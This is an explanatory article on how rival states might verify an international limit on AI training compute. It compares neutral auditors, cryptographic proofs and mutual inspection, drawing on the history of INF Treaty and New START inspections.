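# Mutual inspection by rival states as an alternative to a neutral auditor in AI agreements

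## Three ways to check whether a rival keeps an agreement

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another party is keeping it. Methods range from studying satellite pictures to having a team of foreign officers live beside a factory. Some agreements do without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no formal system of checks, partly because the great powers thought a secret breach would do little to their security. When a secret breach would be dangerous, governments usually want to know before they sign that they could discover one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that the expectation of discovery deters cheating and that verification gives a state that complies an official way to show it.

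The host is the state or company under inspection, and the inspecting side is the state that checks it. Many papers on artificial intelligence call them the "Prover" and the "Verifier". Between rivals, each state usually plays both roles.

The central difficulty is that inspectors must see enough to judge compliance, and what they see may be secret. An inspector who counts warheads at a military base also learns something about the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would learn how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an older case from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a government's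 judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's estimate. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

States can avoid part of this difficulty by monitoring each other from outside. They do this with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's help. Until 1987 the superpowers checked their nuclear arms agreements in this way alone. The method works well for missile silos, which are large and don't move, but much less well for computation. A satellite can show the size of a data center but hardly anything about the work going on inside.

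### The example: a limit on AI training

Suppose two states agree to cap the amount of computation used in any AI training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a cap, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The two governments are far from agreeing to one. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

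An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights by running the model on data, measuring the error, changing the weights slightly and repeating this many times. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Using the model, for instance to answer a question, also takes computation, but far less per use than training. Both run on AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, which are large buildings with their own power supply and cooling.

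The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for limiting computation, even though the worry is about what a model can do. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computation, the hardware is physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. But computation is only a rough measure of ability. Better methods extract more ability from the same amount of computation, and Daley points out that extra computation during use can add abilities without a new training run.

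Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ arithmetical operations per run, and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit then takes about 7 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data center with 10,000 such chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. The inspecting side needs the host to account for only about 92 percent of these, because the remaining 7 million are too few for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method compute accounting.

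The accounting gets harder when the host has ten such data centers and can split one run across them. The unexplained chip-hours at all ten must then total less than the same 7 million, so the host has to account for more than 99 percent of the combined chip-hours. The inspecting side must also check that several declared runs, each under the limit, are not parts of one larger run.

All of this concerns chips that the host has declared. Verifying that it has no others is much harder, because no single observation can settle the question. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take large amounts of evidence of several kinds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections of suspect sites, satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that supply data centers, and protection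 for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the time they are made, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. They doubt that verification could rely mainly on searching for hidden data centers.

The two states still have to decide who or what does the checking. They can trust a neutral auditor, a cryptographic proof or their own inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification somewhat differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods. Its oversight category can include both neutral agencies and a rival's officers, which this section separates because admitting a rival's officers to a facility is very different from admitting a neutral agency.

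### A neutral auditor

A neutral auditor is an organization that checks compliance, belongs to none of the parties, and is meant to have no stake in the result. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors apply safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

To check the training limit, an agency of this type would send staff to the declared data centers. They would count the chips against a register, install cameras and read the logs of the chips' activity. They could also have a sample of the logged work rerun to see whether it gives the recorded result. Both governments would receive the agency's finding, and neither would have to admit the other's officers.

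Each government has to trust the agency's inspectors not to pass on what they learn while inspecting it. Harack and colleagues note that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped. The government also has to trust the agency to be skilled enough to notice a breach by the other side and independent enough to report it.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a dataset of treaties in which the choice of inspectors depends heavily on the number of parties. Agreements between two states use the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases and an institution's inspectors in 4.9 percent. Agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. Two states can manage visits to each other, but hundreds of such visits among many states are very hard to coordinate. AMC Insights adds that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder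 to dismiss as political. The percentages show only what states have chosen, which is not necessarily what works well.

The United States and China may have trouble even finding an auditor they both trust. Many of the countries whose engineers could audit a leading data center have alliances or close trade ties with one of the two. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the case in which no third party has everyone's trust, and considers it a reason to build the checks into the hardware.

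### A cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof shows mathematically that a statement about data or a computation is true, and it can do so without revealing the data. The method is attractive because no trusted person has to look at anything secret.

The simplest tool in this field is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its contents. A hash proves little by itself, but a host that hands over the hash of a training log today cannot pass off an altered log as the original next year, because the hashes would differ. This lets the inspecting side check a sample. Suppose the host has handed over hashes of 10,000 log entries and has falsified one in every hundred. The inspecting side picks 300 at random, and the host opens those, has the work run again, and keeps the other 9,700 closed. The chance that the sample contains no falsified entries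 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), it lets the host convince an auditor that it holds secret data meeting a public condition, without the auditor seeing the data or repeating the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that, applied to training, such a proof certifies that at every step the computer ran the model on the data the host had committed to, calculated the corrections and updated the weights accordingly. The proofs of the single steps can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. Since the size of the model and the amount of data processed largely determine the amount of computation, a certificate could show that a run stayed under the limit. It would also have to cover the starting weights, or the host could begin with weights from an earlier, secret run.

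In this arrangement, a computer does the inspection, using a checking program that both sides can read. They trust the mathematics and the program, but they still have to take everything outside the certified computation on trust. A host that trains a model in secret will not produce a proof of it, and a valid certificate for one run does not show what the same chips did for the rest of the month. Somebody still has to establish which chips exist and where they are. As Daley argues, a zero-knowledge protocol also cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should rule on ambiguous evidence.

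The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rates proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of a model's output, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that proofs of training are too inefficient for large runs. Several designs therefore use an intermediate approach. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a data center that both sides oversee. Programs that both sides have read examine the host's private data there and release only the result. The two states then don't need a person they both trust, but they still have to trust the building.

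### The rivals' own inspectors

In mutual inspection, each party's own inspectors check the other party. American and Soviet officers inspected each other's missile sites, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies.

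Under the training limit, Chinese engineers would inspect American data centers and American engineers would inspect Chinese ones. They would count chips, compare serial numbers, follow cables and choose which log entries to have rerun. Harack and colleagues expect that inspectors relying on their unaided senses would learn little beyond what they came to see, such as the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. That would reassure the host, but a walk through the building can settle little, because a chip working on a forbidden run looks exactly like one answering customers' questions.

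Inspectors need logs, code or measurements to find out what the chips compute, and these can expose secrets. According to Daley, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips are connected and how busy they are, network traffic and the training work itself. A rival could also use this information to work out how fast the other state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie, which sites serve national security and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. There are also millions of AI chips, so Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible. They would use inspectors for a first complete inventory, then for random visits and checks on small parts of the hardware.

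Mutual inspection requires a different kind of trust from inspection by an agency. The inspecting state relies on people it chose and trained, but it must still trust that the host has not staged what they see and that the list of sites is complete. The host can negotiate the rules of access on the assumption that the inspectors will collect intelligence, so it does not need to believe in anyone's good intentions.

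### Distributed trust and impartiality

Distributed trust means relying on several checkers with opposed interests, so that no single checker needs everyone's trust. Vote counts work this way when rival parties send observers. Nobody expects the observers to be fair-minded, but each looks for cheating that would hurt their own candidate, so the count is credible if none of them objects.

Impartiality is a property of a single checker with no stake in the result, whereas distributed trust is a property of a group and can exist even if every member is biased. The difference matters in a dispute. A neutral auditor issues one finding, which both parties and any outsider can use. Mutual inspection produces two findings, each from an interested party, and each government mainly believes its own. If Washington reports that China breached the training limit and Beijing denies it, a third government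 has conflicting accounts from two rivals and no neutral finding to check them against.

Mutual inspection also depends on the two sides having opposed interests. Two leading AI powers that both wanted to stay ahead of everyone else might overlook each other's breaches. Each side also needs technical competence, because even a hostile inspector cannot check a data center they do not understand.

An agency like the IAEA gathers facts, protects the host's secrets, judges whether the facts amount to a breach, and issues a finding that states outside the dispute can use. A cryptographic proof only shows that a computation ran as declared, while keeping the data hidden. Which of these jobs can a rival's inspectors take over? The evidence comes from decades of practice for missiles and nuclear material, but so far only from proposals for AI.

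## Resident inspectors at missile plants under the INF Treaty

Mutual inspection between the superpowers began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each state had three years from June 1, 1988, to destroy its declared missiles, and both met the deadline. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each state could adapt the warheads from its banned missiles for other weapons.

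Before inspections began, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and related equipment, with the coordinates and a diagram of every site. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to check the Soviet list and escort the Soviet officers who came to check the American one. The agency's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, describes this work in great detail, though it is the American side's account of its own success.

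### Five kinds of inspection

In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the lists, in what were called baseline inspections. Sixteen hours before a team landed, its government sent the team members' names but not the name of the site. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team, which reached Moscow on the morning of July 1. After the required wait of at least four hours, Kelley named the missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there, which left the base little time to move anything.

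According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, the base commander at Rechitsa gave the Americans a diagram showing the number and location of all missiles and launchers. The team began its search at 4:01 a.m. It had the right to stay for 24 hours but finished in about eight. Kelley and the leader of the Soviet escorts then signed a report in English and Russian, and each side kept a copy. The report could contain only facts, such as the number of launchers the team had counted.

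To count missiles, the two sides had to agree on what each type looked like. An American team therefore went to six Soviet sites, where it picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment at random from each missile system and measured them. Later American teams used these measurements as their standard, and a Soviet team measured the American missiles in the same way. The measurements also limited searches, because inspectors could search a room, vehicle or container only if it was big enough to hold the smallest item the treaty covered.

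In elimination inspections, each side observed the other's destruction of the missiles. The inspecting side gave 72 hours' notice and could send up to 20 people, who checked the missiles on site against the host's notification and stayed until the host had finished destroying them. American inspectors watched the destruction of all 1,846 Soviet missiles.

A host could declare a base closed once it had removed the missiles, destroyed the launch structures and stopped all related activity. The other side then had 60 days to carry out a close-out inspection. After that the base counted as closed even if nobody had come, but both governments sent a team every time, according to the history's chapter *INF Closeout Inspections*.

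Because a closed base could still reopen in secret, each side could return at short notice to any listed site, working or closed, except former missile factories. The same nine-hour rule applied. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185.

The fifth kind, portal monitoring, is a continuous watch by resident inspectors over everything that leaves a site. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives these totals for the first six years:

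| Inspection | Notice and limits | By American teams | By Soviet or Russian teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 hours before arrival; nine hours to reach the site | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 72 hours before arrival | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Nine hours to reach the site; within 60 days of closure | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Nine hours to reach the site; yearly quota | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | Continuous, with up to 30 residents | 290 | 279 |

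Twenty short-notice visits a year for three years and 15 a year for three more make 105, so both sides had used their whole quota. Portal monitoring was continuous, so the figures for it presumably count changes of personnel. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives final totals of 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The total of 540 is lower than the 554 that the agency had already counted in 1994, so the two offices must have counted differently.

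### A railcar leaves the Votkinsk plant

The Americans chiefly worried that the Soviet Union would keep making the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. The plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages (a stage is a section of a missile with its own motor) and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. An SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister would have looked legal from outside.

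According to the history's chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 meters long, respectively. Inspectors had to detect that 20-centimeter difference through a closed canister. Soviet negotiators themselves proposed that the Americans have imaging equipment for this purpose. The Americans responded with CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar.

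The American compound stood about 50 yards from the plant's main exit, beside the road and the railway. Any shipment big enough to contain an SS-20 had to leave by this exit. The plant could have at most two other exits, and sensors covered those. Inspectors also patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, but they could not enter the plant.

If a railcar carrying an SS-25 left the plant in the summer of 1990, Soviet officials had to declare before it reached the gate that it contained a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20 or its longest stage. The inspectors then measured the railcar. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described an infrared scanner that sent a vehicle's dimensions to a computer, which calculated whether the vehicle was large enough to hold a banned item. Vehicles that were too small could drive on. If the host said that a large vehicle held no missile, it had to show that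 nothing inside was big enough to be one or that the big containers held something else.

This railcar holds a missile, so the Americans measure the canister from outside while a Soviet escort watches and certifies the figures. An inspector then hooks the railcar to a cable that pulls it through the CargoScan building, where an X-ray image shows the length and diameter of the second stage. If these match an SS-25's, the railcar can leave.

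Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a missile and have its canister opened to look inside. The Soviet side did not know in advance which missile the Americans would pick, so every attempt to hide an SS-20 carried some risk even without the X-ray. At the end of each month, the American team leader reported how many railcars carrying missiles had left. The leader and a Soviet escort both signed the report, and the Soviet side could add comments.

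Once an SS-25 had reached its base, satellites could observe it. For up to the first three years, the United States could ask six times a year for a display at a base of its choice. The treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* then gave the Soviet Union six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request.

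Inspectors could monitor the plant from the gate without entering the factory because missiles are large and have to leave through a large exit. A finished AI model can leave a data center through a network cable, so inspectors at the door would miss it.

### The Soviet post at Magna, Utah

The United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one, but for equal treatment it offered a plant in Magna, Utah, for inspection. The Hercules company had made motors for the Pershing II missile there until June 1987. The plant still produced other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates every week. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988, the same day the American resident inspectors reached Votkinsk.

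The Soviet inspectors looked for anything as large as the first stage of a Pershing II. At first that meant cargo more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, which they checked with a tape measure and a measuring rod. They had the right to install their own X-ray machine but chose not to. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, they used four television cameras at Magna, while the Americans had 28 at Votkinsk.

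The Soviet post at Magna, Utah, was politically important but less useful for detecting violations than the American post at Votkinsk, since nobody nearby was making a legal missile that could disguise an illegal one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. The two alternating American commanders at Votkinsk, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, often flew to Magna to check on conditions there. The two posts were also legally linked. If neither country assembled a missile like the SS-25 for 12 months after the treaty's second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor a plant.

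### Rules for a rival's officers

A Soviet officer at the gate of an American defense plant was a security risk. The treaty's inspection protocol tried to reduce this risk by limiting what a hostile inspector could do. Rather than seek impartial inspectors, it required each side to send its own citizens.

Each government submitted a list of up to 200 visiting inspectors and another of up to 200 resident inspectors. The other government had 20 days to respond, and it could reject a proposed resident inspector just by calling the person unacceptable. It could also have an inspector removed later for breaking the rules or committing a crime in the host country.

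Inspectors admitted to the host country had much the same immunity as diplomats. The host could not seize their papers or enter the resident inspectors' living quarters, and it could not prosecute inspectors unless their own government agreed. Without this immunity, a host could have ended an awkward inspection by arresting the team.

Escorts accompanied the inspectors and decided where they could go. The head of the American agency, General Roland Lajoie, told reporters in Utah that the escorts would make sure the Soviet inspectors did their job "but no more." Residents could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, but only with permission and for leisure. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, said 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to request every outing 24 hours ahead, and were often refused.

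The host examined all equipment on arrival, with the inspectors present, and could impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors could use tape measures, portable scales and radiation detectors, but they couldn't take photographs. If they wanted a picture, an escort took it with the inspecting side's instant camera and made two prints, one for each government. The larger machines at the gates were a harder problem because both sides had to accept their design (see "Measuring equipment that two rivals must both accept").

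These inspectors differed most clearly from a neutral auditor's staff in the secrecy rule they followed. They needed permission from their own government, not the host, to disclose what they had learned. Moscow could therefore use everything a Soviet inspector saw, even though the inspector could not talk to the press without its permission. The host's real protection was its control over what inspectors could see.

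Inspectors could also ask the host to explain anything suspicious. If the explanation did not satisfy them, the question went into the inspection report with the host's answer and any photographs. Connell told a reporter that the job was to be skeptical and that the Soviet side had to prove its case. But no one at the site could rule that the host had broken the treaty.

Equal rights gave both sides a reason to keep these rules fair, since a side that restricted foreign inspectors could see its own inspectors restricted in the same way. The pressure was not perfectly equal, because the Americans had more sites to visit and depended on an X-ray machine that the Soviet inspectors did not want. In 1990 that machine caused the most serious dispute of the inspection program.

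### The dispute over CargoScan

American technicians installed the last part of CargoScan in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. Soviet officials disagreed, and in late February they objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays. Lifflander (2015) likewise traces what became known as the "Votkinsk missile crisis" to disagreement over whether the machine was ready.

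According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, the crisis began on March 1, when a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, had it measured and asked for an X-ray, but the Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed the matter.

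On the evening of March 9, the Soviet officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that more would follow without X-rays. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States a treaty right. He ordered photographs and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets opened. Two more railcars with missiles left that day without X-rays, after inspectors had checked them by hand.

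Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The treaty's only forum for disputes was the Special Verification Commission, where the parties themselves discussed problems, with no court or neutral expert to decide who was right. The two governments sent small teams of specialists to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the commission, led the American team, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry led the Soviet one. After five days the teams had agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns without making CargoScan less useful. It was working by the end of March.

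Three things made an agreement possible without a judge. Both governments wanted the treaty to continue. The Soviet objections concerned tapes, safety and procedures, which engineers could change. The Americans could also check the first missile another way, because the treaty let them look inside the canister.

The dispute showed how much a host can delay an inspection by withholding its approval of an instrument. The Americans arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988 and spent almost 21 months there without the machine that Washington considered essential. The dispute did not test how rivals would handle evidence of an actual breach, because nobody had found an SS-20.

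### The end of inspections and the 9M729

The ban on missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years. In December 2000, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to close the two posts, and the inspections ended on May 31, 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that the parties could still use national technical means, such as satellites, and other ways of collecting data to check compliance. Americans continued to monitor Votkinsk under START I, a separate treaty on long-range missiles ("Short-notice inspections under START and New START").

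A dispute over a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, ended the INF Treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the dispute to at least 2013. The United States concluded that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometers. Russia denied this and argued that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

The case was harder than telling an SS-20 from an SS-25. At Votkinsk, both governments accepted the dimensions of the two missiles, so inspectors could settle the matter by measuring. But the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance its standard design could fly before running out of fuel, so a missile could break the ban even if nobody had ever flown it that far. Inspectors could not measure this range directly. Engineers could estimate it from the fuel tank and the engine, but the two sides could then dispute the assumptions.

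A long test flight did not by itself prove a breach. The treaty allowed a state to test a cruise missile for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, provided that the launcher was used only for tests and differed from the launchers of ground-based missiles. The United States therefore had to link evidence of the missile's range to evidence that Russia meant to launch it from the ground, and all of this evidence had to come from intelligence. As late as mid-2018, Washington had published few details, presumably to protect its sources.

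Some arms control specialists proposed a single exchange of visits, in which Americans would examine the 9M729 and Russians would examine the launchers in Romania. This probably would not have helped, because American analysts had reached their conclusion without seeing the missile, and a close look would more likely have confirmed it than changed their minds. Russia could still have disputed the calculation. An inspection can settle such a question only if the two sides first agree on what observation would show compliance, as they had for the second stage of the SS-25.

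Longer inspection rights might not have caught the missile either. Inspectors could watch a plant's gates only if it assembled ballistic missiles that resembled banned ones, so they had no right to monitor a factory that made only new cruise missiles. Short-notice teams could visit only listed sites, and neither state could demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place where it suspects a violation, anywhere else. Inspectors had confirmed the declared stocks, seen the missiles destroyed, revisited old bases and monitored two plants. Both governments had always relied on their own intelligence to find anything outside those places.

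The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, according to the reference page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty required it to state which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but did not require anyone else to confirm them. The withdrawal took effect that August.

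## Short-notice inspections under START and New START

START I and New START limited longer-range weapons rather than banning them, so inspectors had to count weapons that the host could legally keep. Under the INF Treaty, finding one SS-20 would have proved a breach, because the treaty banned that missile outright. START I was signed in July 1991 and expired in December 2009. New START took effect on February 5, 2011, and gave the United States and Russia seven years to get down to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counts as deployed when it is in a working launcher.

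Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they can't count warheads, because several can fit under the nose of one missile. The United States and Russia also keep their warhead designs secret, so each side's inspectors had to count the warheads on the other's missiles without seeing what the warheads looked like.

START I made warheads easier to count by treating every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number, even if it carried fewer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, inspectors only verified that a missile did not exceed the number for its type. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a state could meet the limit by removing some, and the other side needed a way to check the real number.

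### One inspection, from notice to report

Suppose an American team wants to inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos in 2015. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains each step. Washington gives notice at least 32 hours before the team lands, but does not yet name the base. The team has at most ten members, all American citizens from a list of up to 300 people that Russia has already seen. Russia can object to an inspector on the list only on specific grounds, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier violation of the inspection rules. Under the INF Treaty, it could refuse a resident inspector without giving a reason.

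The team lands at one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examine its equipment. Within four hours, the team leader names the base in writing, and Russia then has one hour to freeze it, after which nobody there may take missiles or large containers off the site, open silo doors, or start adding or removing warheads. The escorts have 24 hours to get the team to the base, compared with nine under the INF Treaty. The negotiators chose the longer limit so that teams would arrive safely and on time, but for most of a day no inspector can see whether the base is keeping to the freeze, and only satellites might notice an open silo or a departing missile.

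The escorts also say how many of the base's missiles are present. If fewer than half are present, the team leader can pick another base or fly home without using up an inspection.

At the base, the escorts have an hour for a safety briefing and paperwork. They hand over a written declaration of the number of warheads on each deployed missile there. The team leader chooses one missile only after receiving this declaration, so Russia has committed to a figure for every missile before it knows which one the Americans will check. The hashed training logs described earlier work the same way.

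If Russia understated the warheads on one missile in ten, and American inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile in each of ten inspections a year, they would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one false figure within the year. If only one missile in 50 had a false figure, the chance would drop to about 18 percent. The inspections therefore made it hard to cheat on a large scale but did little to stop a side from adding a few warheads. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2010, reported that Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative at the negotiations, thought this risk of discovery would also deter cheating.

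The escorts now take the team to the chosen silo. The inspectors confirm its coordinates with a satellite navigation receiver supplied by the host. They watch the top edge of the silo from no more than 50 meters away, starting when the door opens, and check that no nearby vehicle contains warheads. The Russian crew removes the front section, the top part of the missile that carries the warheads. Each inspector may then look down into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the crew has removed the entire front section. The inspectors keep the vehicle carrying it in sight until it reaches a prepared building. They may search this building for other warheads and watch or seal its exits.

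Inside, Russian technicians can cover the warheads out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors see the covers, which can be hard or soft, before the technicians put them on, and may measure the hard ones. A cover may hide a warhead's exact shape, but it must not prevent an accurate count. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to count the covered warheads from no more than five meters away. Afterwards, the team checks the building and the space under the missile's nose cone for any warhead the technicians may have removed and hidden.

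The inspectors count reentry vehicles, the casings in which warheads fall back through the atmosphere. The treaty counts each casing on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if it contains a conventional weapon. The inspectors therefore never have to establish that a casing contains a nuclear weapon, which would require an information barrier ("Measuring equipment that two rivals must both accept"). They can count the casings from outside, which reveals little about the secret contents. A limit on AI training has no equally convenient unit to count, because it applies to what the chips compute.

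The team can also have one supposedly empty silo opened and check the base's maintenance building. If the silo contains a missile, the inspectors may count its warheads too. They have 24 hours for everything except the warhead count, which can take as long as necessary.

Finally, the team leader writes a factual report in two originals, each in English and Russian. It includes the host's declaration, the measurements and any photographs, which only the host may take. The Americans can note anything that remains unclear, and the Russians can add an explanation. The team leader and an escort sign both originals, and each government keeps one. As under the INF Treaty, the report contains no verdict. The inspectors' own government receives everything they learned, but they may publish it only if both governments agree, which is a stricter rule than the INF Treaty's.

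### Showing that an object is not nuclear

A front section may also carry decoys or ballast, which do not count as warheads, so a host could avoid counting a warhead by calling it a decoy. Inspectors can therefore select any object that the host declares non-nuclear, and the host must satisfy them that it is. The host may use a neutron detector to do this, because plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons and ordinary ballast does not.

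The inspecting side normally brings the detector. The host first gets a set to examine and has 30 days to accept or refuse it. Accepted sets stay at the airport in tamper-proof containers, so that neither side can alter one unnoticed. Before each inspection, the inspectors test the detector with a small neutron source.

The team first records the natural background radiation at least 50 meters from any missile, which gives a threshold. If the average is above 450 counts, the team tries another spot. The inspectors then choose a point on the disputed object, and the detector takes two readings there from between seven centimeters and two meters away. If the average of these readings is no higher than the threshold, the report records the object as non-nuclear. If it is higher, the report records the average, and whether the object is nuclear remains unresolved.

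The test reveals little because it is meant to show that there are no neutrons. The inspectors do not measure a warhead, and the host may use shields to keep neutrons from nearby warheads away from the detector. A test to identify a real warhead would need more detailed readings, which could reveal the warhead's design.

### Identifiers, data exchanges and notifications

A correct warhead count on one missile is of little use if the host has other missiles that the inspecting side does not know about. New START therefore required each government to mark every missile and heavy bomber with a unique number that it could never change or reuse. The United States planned to use tail numbers for its bombers. If a missile was in a closed canister, the host had to repeat the number on the outside. An inspector who read a number that was not on the list for that base had found either an undeclared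 missile or an undeclared move.

The governments updated their lists every six months, giving the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base as well as the national totals. Between updates, each side notified the other of changes. If it took a missile out of its launcher, for instance, it had to say so within five days. It also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, so that the other side's satellites could follow the missile. These warnings partly replaced the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, whom New START did not retain.

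Lying was harder because a false notification that a missile had moved from one base to another had to match satellite pictures, the next six-month update and the number an inspector might read at either base.

New START had two types of inspection, and each government could carry out 18 a year in total:

| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota for each side | 10 | 8 |
| Places | Bases for deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers | Storage, repair and loading sites, test ranges, former bases, and sites where the host destroys or converts weapons |
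| What inspectors check | Declared numbers and types, and the warheads on one chosen missile or the weapons on up to three bombers | Numbers and types of weapons not deployed, and whether the host has really destroyed or converted weapons |
| Time on site | As long as the warhead count takes, then up to 24 hours; 30 hours at an air base | 24 hours, or 12 to confirm destruction or conversion |

The total of 1,550 warheads was partly a convention, because the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry more than that, but neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have given zero.

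The first American team arrived in Russia on April 13, 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Each country used all 18 of its inspections that year, and by the spring of 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Over the life of the treaty, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The last inspections took place in early 2020, so the two countries used nearly all of their combined quota of 36 a year until then.

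START I allowed more short-notice inspections than New START, giving each side 28 a year in four types, and it also provided for resident inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes the New START system as less costly and less complex. The amount of checking fell by less than the number of inspections, because a single Type One inspection under New START covered both a base's declared figures and the warheads on a missile. START I had required separate visits for these.

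### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

If the two sides disagreed about an inspection, they took the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which consisted only of delegations from the two governments. The commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and whenever either side requested a session. Each side could put any compliance question on the agenda. The commission could also change technical details of the inspection rules without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

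This flexibility helped with the kind of problem that had delayed CargoScan. New START listed the permitted models of equipment in advance, and the parties presumed that these models could not be used to spy. A host could still impound a device it thought had been modified. The team leader and the escort could settle the matter on the spot, and if they failed, it went to the commission.

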